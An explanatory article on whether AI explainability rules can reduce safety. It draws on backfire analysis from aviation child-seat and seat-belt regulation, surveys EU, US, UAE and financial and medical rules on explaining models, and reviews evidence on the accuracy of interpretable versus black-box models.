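# Unintended consequences of AI safety rules and explainability requirements

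## How a safety rule can reduce safety

Governments use safety regulation to limit the harm that products and activities do to people. It covers aircraft, cars, medicines and pesticides, and lawmakers have recently extended it to artificial intelligence (AI). Under many AI rules, companies and public bodies that use computer systems to grant loans, diagnose disease or screen job applicants must be able to explain how the systems work or why they produced a particular result. Supporters expect such rules to expose errors and bias and to give people grounds for contesting a decision. Critics say some of these rules make people less safe by pushing developers towards methods that are easier to explain but make more mistakes.

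Economists, lawyers and doctors have argued for half a century about the side effects of car, aviation and environmental rules. Most of the ideas useful for judging AI rules come from that debate.

### What counts as a backfire

A rule backfires when total harm with the rule is greater than it would have been without it. To find the total, list everything people use for the purpose in question, including whatever they turn to when the rule makes one option dearer or unavailable. For each item, multiply the number of uses (n) by the average harm per use (h), then add up the results:

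H = n₁h₁ + n₂h₂ + n₃h₃ + …

The rule backfires if H is higher with the rule than without it. The baseline is what would have happened without the rule, including what people would have used instead. A safety rule normally lowers h for the product it covers, but H can still rise if enough people switch to a more dangerous substitute or start using the safer product more dangerously.

Mistakes about the baseline are easy to make. Opponents of asbestos removal, for instance, point to the injuries that removal workers suffer. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener notes in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998) that the relevant figure is the difference between these workers' injury rate and the risk they would have run in other jobs, not the full injury rate.

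A rule can disappoint without backfiring. A rule that saves a few lives at enormous expense wastes money but still lowers H, and one that people follow only on paper leaves H unchanged. Other rules do harm that regulators know about and accept because the gain is larger. By 1997, according to US government figures that Wiener cites, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Total deaths fell, so this was not a backfire. Lawmakers may also accept a higher H to protect something other than safety, such as a loan applicant's right to know the reasons for a refusal. Such a rule backfires as a safety measure but may still do what lawmakers intended.

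### Child seats on aircraft

US rules allow a child under two to fly on an adult's lap, though all sides agree that a child seat is safer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, has asked for decades for a requirement that infants have their own seats. It asked again in June 2025, after investigating the Alaska Airlines flight that lost a door plug in mid-air with three infants on laps (CNN, 2025). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes the rules, has not required seats, mainly because some families would drive rather than pay for another ticket, and driving is much more dangerous than flying.

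How many families would have to switch before the rule cost lives? Three medical researchers, Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, worked it out. Children under two board US flights about 6.5 million times a year, and seats for all of them would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year. Against this stands the risk on the road. The researchers assumed 300 extra miles of driving for each flight avoided, a fuller car than average, and careful, sober drivers with 0.3 times the usual death rate. On those inputs, if every family switched, road deaths would rise by about 12.9 a year and air deaths would fall by about 5.4. The break-even share is therefore

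0.405 ÷ (12.9 − 5.4) ≈ 5.4%.

The rule causes more deaths than it prevents if more than about 5% of families drive instead of flying. That threshold rises to about 13% if the average flight avoided is only 200 miles, and falls to about 1% if these parents drive no more safely than anyone else. Newman and colleagues put the threshold's likely range at 5 to 10%. If no family switched to driving, the rule would still save lives, but they estimated that it would cost about $1.3 billion per death prevented at $200 a ticket, which is very poor value.

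They did not estimate how many families would switch to driving, and the rule's net effect depends on that number. The FAA has estimated it twice. In a 1995 report to Congress, it put the share at about 20% and expected a net increase of 82 deaths over ten years. It still expected a net increase if infants paid only a quarter of the full fare, according to *Child Restraint Systems* (2005), a notice in the US government's official journal. The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) estimated that an extra ticket would raise the cost of an average family's trip by 45%. The agency assumed that a third of families would then drive on trips under 500 miles, and that the share would shrink with distance to 5% on trips of 1,000 to 1,499 miles. Under those assumptions, about 14% of all families flying with infants would switch, adding 6.4 billion vehicle miles and 72 deaths over ten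 years. The FAA expected the rule to save at most one infant's life, since seats would have prevented only three deaths in the previous 32 years and none since 1994. With the same mix of trips, the added deaths would cancel that gain if just one family in 500 switched to driving.

However, the switching rates are assumptions, and the FAA conceded that nobody has established them precisely. The NTSB's *Analysis of Diversion to Automobile* (2004) pressed this point and looked instead at periods when Americans flew less. In 2002, after the September 11 attacks, 8.3% fewer passengers boarded domestic flights than in 2000. Over the same period, motor vehicle deaths of children under five also fell, from 539 to 472. The NTSB staff found no sign of the predicted harm to children.

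This is real data where the FAA had only a model, but it cannot settle the matter because the predicted effect is too small to detect. The FAA predicted about seven additional deaths a year, including parents. More than 3,500 people died in 2009 in crashes involving passenger vehicles on interstate highways alone, and ordinary variation from year to year would hide a change of seven. The staff themselves credited child seats in cars with much of the fall. They also argued that regulators would never exempt passengers over 80 from wearing a seat belt, so they should not exempt infants, the one group that cannot hold on. That is an argument about equal protection, and a sum of expected deaths does not answer it. The FAA still has the stronger case on total deaths, because the rule would increase them even if the FAA's estimate were several times too high. Infants may still fly on laps, and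 the blogger Kaufman (2026), in *Allow Carriers on Planes*, calls the decision one of his favourite examples of thoughtful rulemaking.

### Drivers who take back the safety gain

Families avoid the cost of a child-seat rule by changing how they travel, but people can also keep the regulated product and use it less carefully. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had done this after the first federal car-safety rules, which in 1966 required seat belts and other devices in all vehicles. Looking back in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he said he had found that the rules caused more accidents, that the accidents were less harmful, and that the number of drivers killed did not change. More accidents would mean more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, whom seat belts do not protect, and later researchers have looked for the effect there.

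Most later studies have found less extra risk-taking than Peltzman did. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some, but the engineering gains appeared to far outweigh it. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) concluded that belt use reduces deaths, though by less than the official estimate, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers compensate with riskier driving. The longest test, *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022), used data from 1983 to 2019 to compare US states before and after they let police stop drivers simply for not wearing a belt. Deaths among vehicle occupants fell by 5 to 9%. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not rise in the main analysis, although they did in a few alternative versions, such as some that gave populous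 states more weight.

In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, the economists Maheshri and Winston (2026) cite an earlier study of theirs in which riskier driving appeared to offset the benefit of early airbags and antilock brakes. They also note that researchers who use crash tests and police crash reports find that seat belts cut deaths by 40 to 60%, while those who compare whole states find a reduction nearer 10%. Maheshri and Winston attribute the larger figures to methods that ignore how drivers respond and leave out everyone who never crashed. Part of the gap would exist anyway, because a state law changes the habits of only some drivers, while a crash test measures what a belt does for a person wearing one.

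Peltzman now calls the 1975 paper "a primitive piece of work" but stands by the theory, and says the remaining dispute is about how large the response is in particular cases. For seat-belt laws, the response looks too small to undo the benefit, which theory alone could not have shown.

### Trading one risk for another

The usual terms for such cases come from *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995), a collection of case studies in health and environmental policy. The target risk is the danger a rule is meant to reduce, and a countervailing risk is any danger the rule creates or increases. In one of Wiener's examples, a ban on asbestos targets cancer but might also deprive car makers of the best lining for brake pads and so cause deaths on the road.

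With a given technology, regulators may only be able to reduce one risk by accepting less protection against another. For example, weakening an airbag makes it kill fewer children but also save fewer adults. Wiener calls a change "risk-superior" if it reduces both risks, as an airbag that adjusts itself to the passenger would. A modest equivalent in air travel is that airlines could let parents put a child seat in an empty adjacent seat for free. Newman and colleagues report that the FAA modelled this option and found it far better than a mandate.

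According to Wiener, regulators may overlook countervailing risks because of narrow official remits, selective attention to certain hazards, the influence of vocal interest groups, and the cost of analysis. The visibility of the victims also matters. In an editorial on the child-seat study, Bishai (2003) contrasted identifiable tragedies in the air with the greater number of predictable car crashes that might replace them. An infant who dies in a plane crash can be identified, but nobody can tell which families killed on the road would have lived if they had flown.

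This does not mean that safety rules usually backfire. Wiener thinks three decades of risk regulation almost certainly did more good than harm. Whipple wrote in *Redistributing Risk* that no one knows how often safety measures shift risk elsewhere, and that many, if not most, work without doing so conspicuously. Esty reports in *What's the Risk in Risk?* that environmentalists feared that putting risk analysis at the centre of policy would inhibit regulation altogether. Possible side effects are easy to suggest, so they should not count for much until someone has quantified them.

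### Models and explanations

Explainability rules for AI require developers to explain trained models. A trained model is a program that turns information about a case into a prediction or other output, using numbers that its developers did not set by hand. Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients are likely to return as emergencies within a month of going home. Its developers gather the records of past patients, including whether they returned. The program starts with arbitrary numbers and makes a prediction for each record. A training procedure repeatedly compares the predictions with the outcomes and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the errors. The developers then test the model on records they held back from training. A common test score is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case (here, a patient who returned) above a random negative one. A score of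 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

An interpretable model is a model whose every step a person can follow, such as a short decision tree or a points score. For example, a hospital might give patients two points for each emergency admission in the past year, one for being over 75 and one for living alone, then make a follow-up call to anyone who reaches four. A nurse can check the sum and notice if nobody entered last month's admission.

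A black-box model is too complex for a person to follow from input to output. A large neural network, for example, may contain millions or billions of learned numbers. Its owner can print them all out and still be unable to explain, in terms a doctor could use, why a particular patient scored high. A simple points score that a company keeps secret is different, because people could follow it if the company published it.

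Developers often respond to the difficulty with a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a black-box model's output that a separate method produces afterward. One such method changes the inputs one at a time, records how much the prediction changes, and lists the inputs that changed it most. The list simplifies the model and can be inaccurate. A points score doesn't have this problem because the calculation is itself the explanation.

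Some black-box models, such as the language models behind chatbots, also have no single purpose, and other companies adapt them to many tasks. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that this generality makes the model itself a poor target for rules, which may not track where risk arises. In the formula above, h is a property of the use rather than the model, because the same system can draft a birthday greeting or summarise a patient's drug allergies.

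### The case against explanation mandates

An explanation mandate is a legal or supervisory requirement that an AI system or its decisions be explainable. The argument that such a mandate reduces safety has four premises:

1. The rule changes which method is used.
2. The new method performs worse.
3. The worse performance causes more harm.
4. The explanation gained does not prevent as much harm as the worse performance causes.

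In a hypothetical example, a hospital's black-box model misses 100 patients in danger. Staff catch 20 of them by other means, so 80 come to harm. An explainability rule then makes the hospital switch to a points score, which misses 120. Staff can see how the score works, so they catch more of its mistakes. If they catch 30, then 90 patients come to harm and the rule has made patients less safe. If they catch 50, then 70 come to harm and the rule has made patients safer, even though the score misses more patients than the black-box model did.

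The argument needs all four premises. The first is false if the hospital keeps its black-box model and attaches a post-hoc explanation. If the hospital gives up on models altogether, the black-box model has to be compared with unaided human judgement. Computer scientists disagree about the second premise, and some hold that interpretable models often do just as well. The third depends on the use, since a worse ranking of films doesn't injure anyone. The fourth depends on whether doctors, loan officers and inspectors who receive an explanation catch errors they would otherwise have missed.

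A mandate or another AI safety rule can also backfire in ways that do not depend on these premises:

- **False confidence:** people who receive an explanation or a safety label may trust a system more than its record deserves, and check it less.
- **Shifted duties:** a rule may move safety work between the general-purpose developer, which builds a model others adapt to many uses, and the deployer, the company or public body that adapts or uses it for a particular purpose, and leave the work with whichever is less able to do it; game theorists have shown that a weak rule can lower safety in this way.
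- **Lost or frozen products:** the cost of compliance may keep a safer product off the market, or hold it at an outdated version, while people go on using something more dangerous.

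## What the law requires by way of explanation

The first premise of the case against explanation mandates is that they change which method developers use. Whether they do depends on what a rule demands. Lawmakers and supervisors have applied four kinds of pressure:

- a ban on using models that people cannot understand
- a duty to explain individual decisions to the people they affect
- a duty to document a system for those who use or inspect it
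- an exemption from other regulation, open only to products whose users can check the reasoning

Only a ban forces a developer to give up a black-box model. The other three let the developer choose the method, although they may make an interpretable model cheaper or legally safer.

### The prediction that Europe would outlaw deep learning

In January 2018 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos warned on Twitter that the European Union was about to outlaw deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He expected the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), due to apply from that May, to require algorithms to explain their output.

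Deep learning stayed legal, and the AI Act that the EU passed in 2024 has a chapter of duties for developers of general-purpose models, which are very large neural networks. Domingos was right that a duty to explain was coming, at least for some decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR lets people refuse decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect them, unless a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has consented. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in the GDPR's preamble, and in 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the regulation contained no right to one.

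The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled the point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet rated CK a poor risk. When CK asked why, the firm cited trade secrecy. It disclosed a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent showed that CK had very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

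The court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand them. The firm also could not excuse itself by saying that the calculation was too complicated. But the court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

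A company with a black-box model can give that kind of answer. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. A bank can give this explanation without understanding how its model works, by rerunning the model with higher incomes until the decision changes. An interpretable model is also less of a legal advantage than it might seem, since its owner still has to put the formula into plain words.

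CK's case may have involved a points score that the firm had kept secret, rather than a black-box model. An expert appointed by the Austrian court said CK should receive the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data earned the same value, which sounds like a description of a points score.

Article 22 applies to a points score as much as to a neural network, so a company cannot avoid it by simplifying its model, but it may be able to by having a person make the decision. The CJEU narrowed that option in 2023 when it ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but they were not yet law when amendments to the AI Act took effect in July 2026,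 as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds a duty to document and another right to an explanation, both for "high-risk" systems. This legal category covers AI used in areas such as hiring, education, essential services and law enforcement, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices.

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and describe its foreseeable risks. They must also describe any features that help explain its output, but only "where applicable" (European Commission, *Article 13*). A hospital can interpret a risk score of 80% if it knows how often patients with that score turn out to be ill, even if nobody can follow the calculation.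 The article therefore seems to allow black-box models, though a strict regulator could read "interpret" as requiring more.

No developer has yet had to comply with Article 13. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed the article from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. It attributes a heavier burden on companies than lawmakers had expected to late technical standards and other delays. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the date for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Any effect on developers' methods so far must come from preparing for the rule.

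Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects them. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even when a person makes the final decision. But according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer need only explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer might say that a test score decided who got an interview and that the applicant's score was below the cut-off. The article does not expressly require the employer to explain how the model produced the score.

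It is unclear in practice when this right takes effect. The amendments postponed only the high-risk rules in the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is outside that chapter, so it applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows. A deployer could argue that there are no high-risk systems for the right to cover until December 2027.

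### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation required American lenders to explain their decisions long before neural networks became a concern. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It is not enough to say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary lets lenders choose how to identify the reasons. One method it accepts is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, then report the factors with the largest shortfalls.

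Giving specific reasons for a refusal is easy with a points score and much harder with a black-box model, which does not award separate points for each factor. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees consumer lending, said that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot identify those reasons. It added that lenders who rely on explanations produced after the fact must be able to confirm that they are accurate, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and regulation.

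This requirement pushes lenders towards interpretable models more strongly than the GDPR does, because a lender that reports the wrong reasons breaks the law even if the applicant finds them clear. It does not prescribe a method, so a lender may use a neural network if it can establish which factors counted most against each applicant.

### Banks and insurers

Banks use models to decide whom to lend to and to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. Supervisors therefore issue guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed such guidance from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found that much of it never mentions explainability but implies it in other expectations. For example, banks must document a model's assumptions and logic, and have people who did not build the model check that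 it is sound.

The guidance differs most over models that banks buy from other companies, which may refuse to reveal how their products work. US guidance from 2011 said that banks might have to rely more on testing how outputs change with inputs and on comparisons with other models. Japan's guidance accepts that checks of these models may have to use the best information available. The UAE's central bank was much stricter in 2022, saying that a firm that does not fully understand a third-party model must not consider it fit for purpose.

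Of all the rules here, this is the closest to a ban on black-box models. Read literally, it would exclude many products that financial firms already use. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of UK respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because these relied on third-party models. But a UAE bank could demand better documentation from its supplier or build its own black-box model, which this provision does not cover. The provision's effect also depends on whether "fully understood" means following every calculation or only knowing how the supplier built and tested the model.

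Insurance supervisors have been more flexible. A 2025 paper from their international association, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, suggests that insurers consider simpler models where an AI system poses high risks or the tools for explaining it have limitations. It also lists ways to keep a complex model, such as adding a post-hoc explanation or using the model only to challenge and refine a traditional one. An insurer that cannot reach the desired level of explainability should consider other safeguards, such as human oversight.

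Financial guidance can also favour simpler models without mentioning them. Supervisors expect banks to check riskier models more often and more thoroughly, and complexity is one factor in how risky a model is considered. A bank that chooses a neural network therefore takes on extra work. The rules for models that set capital for credit losses also call for results that are "plausible and intuitive". Dutch supervisors have pointed out that AI sometimes produces unintuitive estimates that turn out to be better than those of traditional models. A bank that followed the rule strictly might have to discard the better estimate.

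It is hard to tell how much the rules affect banks' choice of models, because bankers have their own reasons to avoid models they do not understand. Some would choose simpler models without any rule, and those choices should not be counted as effects of the rules. The rules also have not kept machine learning out of capital calculations altogether. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used it to calculate capital for credit risk.

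### Medical software that escapes regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device, and a company may need its clearance or approval before selling a product. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, a product must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
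3. It supports a professional's decision or provides recommendations about it.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A product that fails any of these criteria can still be sold, but as a regulated device. The fourth criterion therefore gives developers a reason to make their software explainable without banning software that isn't. Software that reads scans fails the first criterion however well its maker can explain it, so developers of image-reading neural networks would not escape device regulation by switching to a simpler method.

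For everyone else, much depends on how the FDA interprets the criteria. Its guidance is not binding, but it shows developers which products the agency means to regulate. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) interpreted the criteria narrowly. Software could show a list of options, even a ranked one, but a single diagnosis or treatment failed the third criterion. The FDA was concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. It reasoned that a doctor who sees only one answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information. Software for urgent decisions also failed, as did any that gave a patient's risk score for a particular disease. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* noted that various products that qualified under a 2019 draft no longer did.

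This encouraged developers to build software that matched patients to published guidelines and displayed several options. A developer whose model strongly favoured one diagnosis had a reason to add alternatives and leave out the probability. Doctors could then learn less from the same model. The 2022 version also did not favour models for being interpretable. A points score for heart disease that any nurse could add up would have failed the third criterion because its output is a risk score.

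*FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* (McCarty, 2026) says the 2022 guidance set "a dismal record for pushback". The FDA relaxed that guidance in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), published on 6 January and reissued with slight corrections on 29 January. Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other criteria. Its examples include software that recommends one particular antibiotic, and software that predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Software that predicts such events in the next 24 hours remains a regulated device. The FDA still counts urgency against a product, but now mainly under the fourth criterion, according to the National Law Review.

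Developers now have less reason to pad their lists and more reason to focus on the fourth criterion. For that criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the general approach, the data and the validation results, along with relevant information about the individual patient. The agency includes AI techniques among the approaches a developer might describe.

In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It fails the fourth criterion because doctors do not learn enough about which patient information it considers, how independent and representative its data were, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The developer could try to fix this by disclosing more and adding a post-hoc explanation, without changing the model. But the FDA's three examples of software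 that passes use practice guidelines, published clinical studies and a comparison with similar patients, so a cautious developer would probably build something like those instead.

Software that qualifies for the exemption skips the FDA's review, while a black-box competitor may have to show the agency that it is safe and effective. If doctors do not check the basis of the exempt software's recommendations, patients are protected by neither FDA review nor a doctor's scrutiny.

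### How often the law forces a method

| Rule | Kind of pressure | Status in late 2026 | Can a developer or user keep a black-box model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE standard on third-party models | Ban | Issued in 2022 | Not a bought-in model that the firm does not fully understand |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Duty to explain decisions | In force; amendments proposed | Yes, with an intelligible account of the result |
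| AI Act, Article 86 | Duty to explain decisions | Formally applies; unclear in practice until December 2027 | Yes |
| US credit-denial notices | Duty to explain decisions | In force | Yes, if the lender can identify the true main reasons |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Duty to document | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably, if deployers can interpret the output |
| Other bank guidance | Duty to document | Varies by country | Usually, with closer scrutiny |
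| Insurance supervisors' paper | Duty to explain and document | Advice, published in 2025 | Yes, with safeguards; simpler models are one option |
| US exemption for clinical software | Conditional exemption | Revised in January 2026 | Yes, as a regulated device, or exempt if doctors can review its basis |

Only the UAE rule comes close to forbidding a model because people cannot understand it, and it covers only models bought from others. US credit law can have the same effect on a lender that cannot work out why its model reached a decision. The other six rules leave the choice of method open and at most influence it, most clearly in bank supervision and clinical software.

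The first premise is therefore usually false if it means the law forces developers to change methods. It may still be true of developers who switch to save trouble, but the legal texts don't show how many do. As with the child-seat rule, the harm depends on how many switch and what they switch to.

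## Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Even a rule that lets developers choose their method may lead some to give up a black-box model. The second premise of the case against explanation mandates is that the model that replaces it makes more mistakes. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes one camp of computer scientists that expects accuracy to fall as explainability rises and another that considers this trade-off uncommon in practice.

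### Two sources of error

A trained model can go wrong because its form is too limited to capture the pattern in the data, or because its developer had too few examples to find the best model of that form. Let B be the lowest average error on new cases that any model of a given kind could achieve, and let e be the extra error of the model the developer actually trains. The trained interpretable model then has an error of Bᵢ + eᵢ, and a model trained without restriction has an error of Bᵤ + eᵤ. Subtracting the second from the first gives

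difference = (Bᵢ − Bᵤ) − (eᵤ − eᵢ).

The class gap is Bᵢ − Bᵤ, and the extra estimation error is eᵤ − eᵢ. The class gap cannot be negative, because a developer with no restrictions may use any model, including interpretable ones such as a points score. The best unrestricted model is therefore at least as good as the best interpretable one.

But developers can't identify the best possible model from limited data. A larger class contains more models that fit the training records by luck, and the developer may pick one of those. The model chosen from a larger class therefore usually falls further short of the best in its class. If this extra error exceeds the accuracy gap between the best model in the larger class and the best interpretable model, the interpretable model the developer chooses will make fewer mistakes.

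The number of records can determine which model is more accurate. When a developer fits a formula with d adjustable numbers to n records, a standard approximation for the estimation error is σ²d/n, where σ² measures the noise, the part of the outcome that the inputs cannot predict. Suppose that the interpretable formula has 10 adjustable numbers, the complex one has 110, and the noise is 1. Suppose also that the class gap is 0.02, meaning that the complex formula's error would be 0.02 lower with unlimited records. The complex formula's extra estimation error is then 100/n. With 1,000 records this is 0.10, so the interpretable model's total error is lower by 0.08. With 50,000 records it is only 0.002, so the complex model's total error is lower by 0.018. The two models have equal error at 5,000 records.

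Noise favours the simpler model. It raises the lowest achievable error of both classes equally, so the gap between them doesn't change, but it makes the best model harder to find. In the example, doubling the noise moves the break-even point to 10,000 records.

Large neural networks do not obey this formula, because developers can stop them from fitting chance patterns in the data, and some networks have more adjustable numbers than records. An interpretable model can also have a large estimation error if its developer searches badly for the best model in its class. The subtraction still holds in every case, and it separates the dispute into two questions, one about the class gap and one about how much data developers have.

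### How an additive model works

The interpretable models that come closest to black boxes in recent tests are mostly additive models. Such a model gives each input its own curve, reads a number off each curve and adds the numbers up:

score = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₖ(xₖ)

In a hospital's model of emergency readmissions, the curve for age might be flat until 65 and then climb. Suppose every patient starts at −2.0, and one patient gets +1.1 for two emergency admissions in the past year, +0.3 for being 80 and +0.2 for living alone. The total is −0.4, which a fixed formula converts to a 40% chance of readmission. A doctor can print the curves and see what each input contributed. According to *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025), modern software usually builds each curve from a set of simple shapes and penalises roughness,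 so that the curve does not follow every random variation in the data.

An additive model cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on another. For example, two drugs might be safe together but harmful alone. If equal numbers of patients take neither drug, both, only the first, or only the second, an additive model that uses only these two inputs has an AUC of exactly 0.5, no better than guessing, whatever curves the developer chooses. A decision tree that splits on one drug and then the other predicts every case correctly.

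Developers can fix this by adding terms for pairs of inputs. The best-known model of this kind is the explainable boosting machine, which builds its curves from many small decision trees. Each tree uses one input and corrects a little of the remaining error, and training cycles through the inputs repeatedly. It then adds a surface for each of the pairs that reduce the error most. The model still can't capture interactions among three or more inputs. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy where such interactions dominate, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

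Whether a person can follow a model with many pairs is debatable. Forty inputs form 780 pairs, and Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the surfaces in explainable boosting machines are so irregular that practitioners cannot meaningfully interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike restricted each surface to a simple hill-like shape and tested the resulting model on six tables. It was about as accurate as an additive model without pairs and approached the accuracy of models with unrestricted pairs. Even within this family, then, models that meet the strictest reading of "interpretable" are somewhat less accurate.

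### The argument from many good models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known critic of the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In 2019 she urged developers to stop explaining black-box models used for high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. Her criticism is mainly about tables of data in which each column has a clear meaning, such as a person's age, income or number of previous arrests.

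Rudin starts by observing that many different models often predict about equally well. If chance largely determines who repays a loan, even the best model is only somewhat better than a rough rule, and many models fall between the two in accuracy. A test on 1,000 applicants measures an error rate of 20% only to within about 2.5 percentage points, so the developer often cannot tell which of these models is best. When the set of nearly equal models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. A developer who looks for that model then loses little accuracy, so the class gap in the subtraction above is small.

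This argument is only about what is likely, and there are exceptions. Suppose an outcome depended on whether an odd number of ten yes-or-no answers were "yes". A decision tree would need 1,024 endpoints to predict it, and no short tree would do better than chance. Real tables of data seldom follow such a rule, but only testing can show how close they come. A small test may also miss a difference in accuracy between two models that matters when a company applies them to millions of people.

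*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) reports that modern algorithms can find short trees and rule lists about as accurate as black boxes. It also describes sparse additive models as currently the most common kind in financial risk scoring. A lender that already uses one would lose no accuracy under an explanation mandate, because it would not have to switch models. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) cites work in which some interpretable models in other areas of finance achieved excellent risk and return at a low "cost of explainability". However, it also reports that financial institutions usually find their most accurate models to be the least transparent.

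Older evidence is harder to interpret. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. Hand took this as a reason to prefer simple models, but a critic could argue that the lost predictive power, up to 10% in these cases, matters.

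### Simple rules that can always be improved

The strongest theoretical result on the other side concerns fairness as well as accuracy. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) considered rules that rank applicants and admit those at the top, as a college or lender does. They judged a rule by its efficiency (the average merit of the people admitted) and its equity (the share of them from a disadvantaged group). They proved that for any simple rule, another rule does at least as well on both measures for every number of people admitted, and strictly better on both for at least one number.

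The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The designer of the rule knows every applicant's true merit, which depends on the applicant's features and not on their group.
- At higher levels of merit, there are more advantaged applicants for each disadvantaged one.
- A simple rule sorts applicants into cells by looking at some features and ignoring others, and scores everyone in a cell at the cell's average merit. At least one cell mixes people of different merit.
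- Every combination of features occurs in both groups, and different sets of applicants do not have the same average merit by coincidence.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate the problem with a college that stops reading admission essays. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that 200 people apply for 50 places:

| Grades and essay | Merit | Advantaged applicants | Disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
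| High grades, strong essay | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| High grades, weak essay | 6 | 30 | 20 |
| Low grades, strong essay | 4 | 20 | 30 |
| Low grades, weak essay | 1 | 10 | 40 |

If the college looks only at grades, it cannot distinguish between the 100 applicants with high grades, whose average merit is 8. It draws 50 of them at random, of whom 15 on average are disadvantaged. Now suppose that it first admits the ten disadvantaged applicants with high grades and strong essays, then draws the other 40 from the remaining 90 with high grades. Average merit rises to 8.2, and about 19 of those admitted are disadvantaged. Two other rules are possible:

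| Rule | Average merit of those admitted | Disadvantaged people admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 8.0 | 15 |
| Grades, with priority for disadvantaged applicants who have high grades and strong essays | 8.2 | About 19 |
| Grades and group | 8.3 | 0 |
| Grades and essays for everyone | 10.0 | 10 |

The "grades and group" row illustrates Kleinberg and Mullainathan's second result. If the college ignores essays, it can use an applicant's group to help predict the quality of the essay. Among applicants with high grades, average merit is 8.3 for advantaged applicants and 7.3 for disadvantaged ones, so a college that cares only about merit gains by discriminating. It would have no such incentive if it read the essays.

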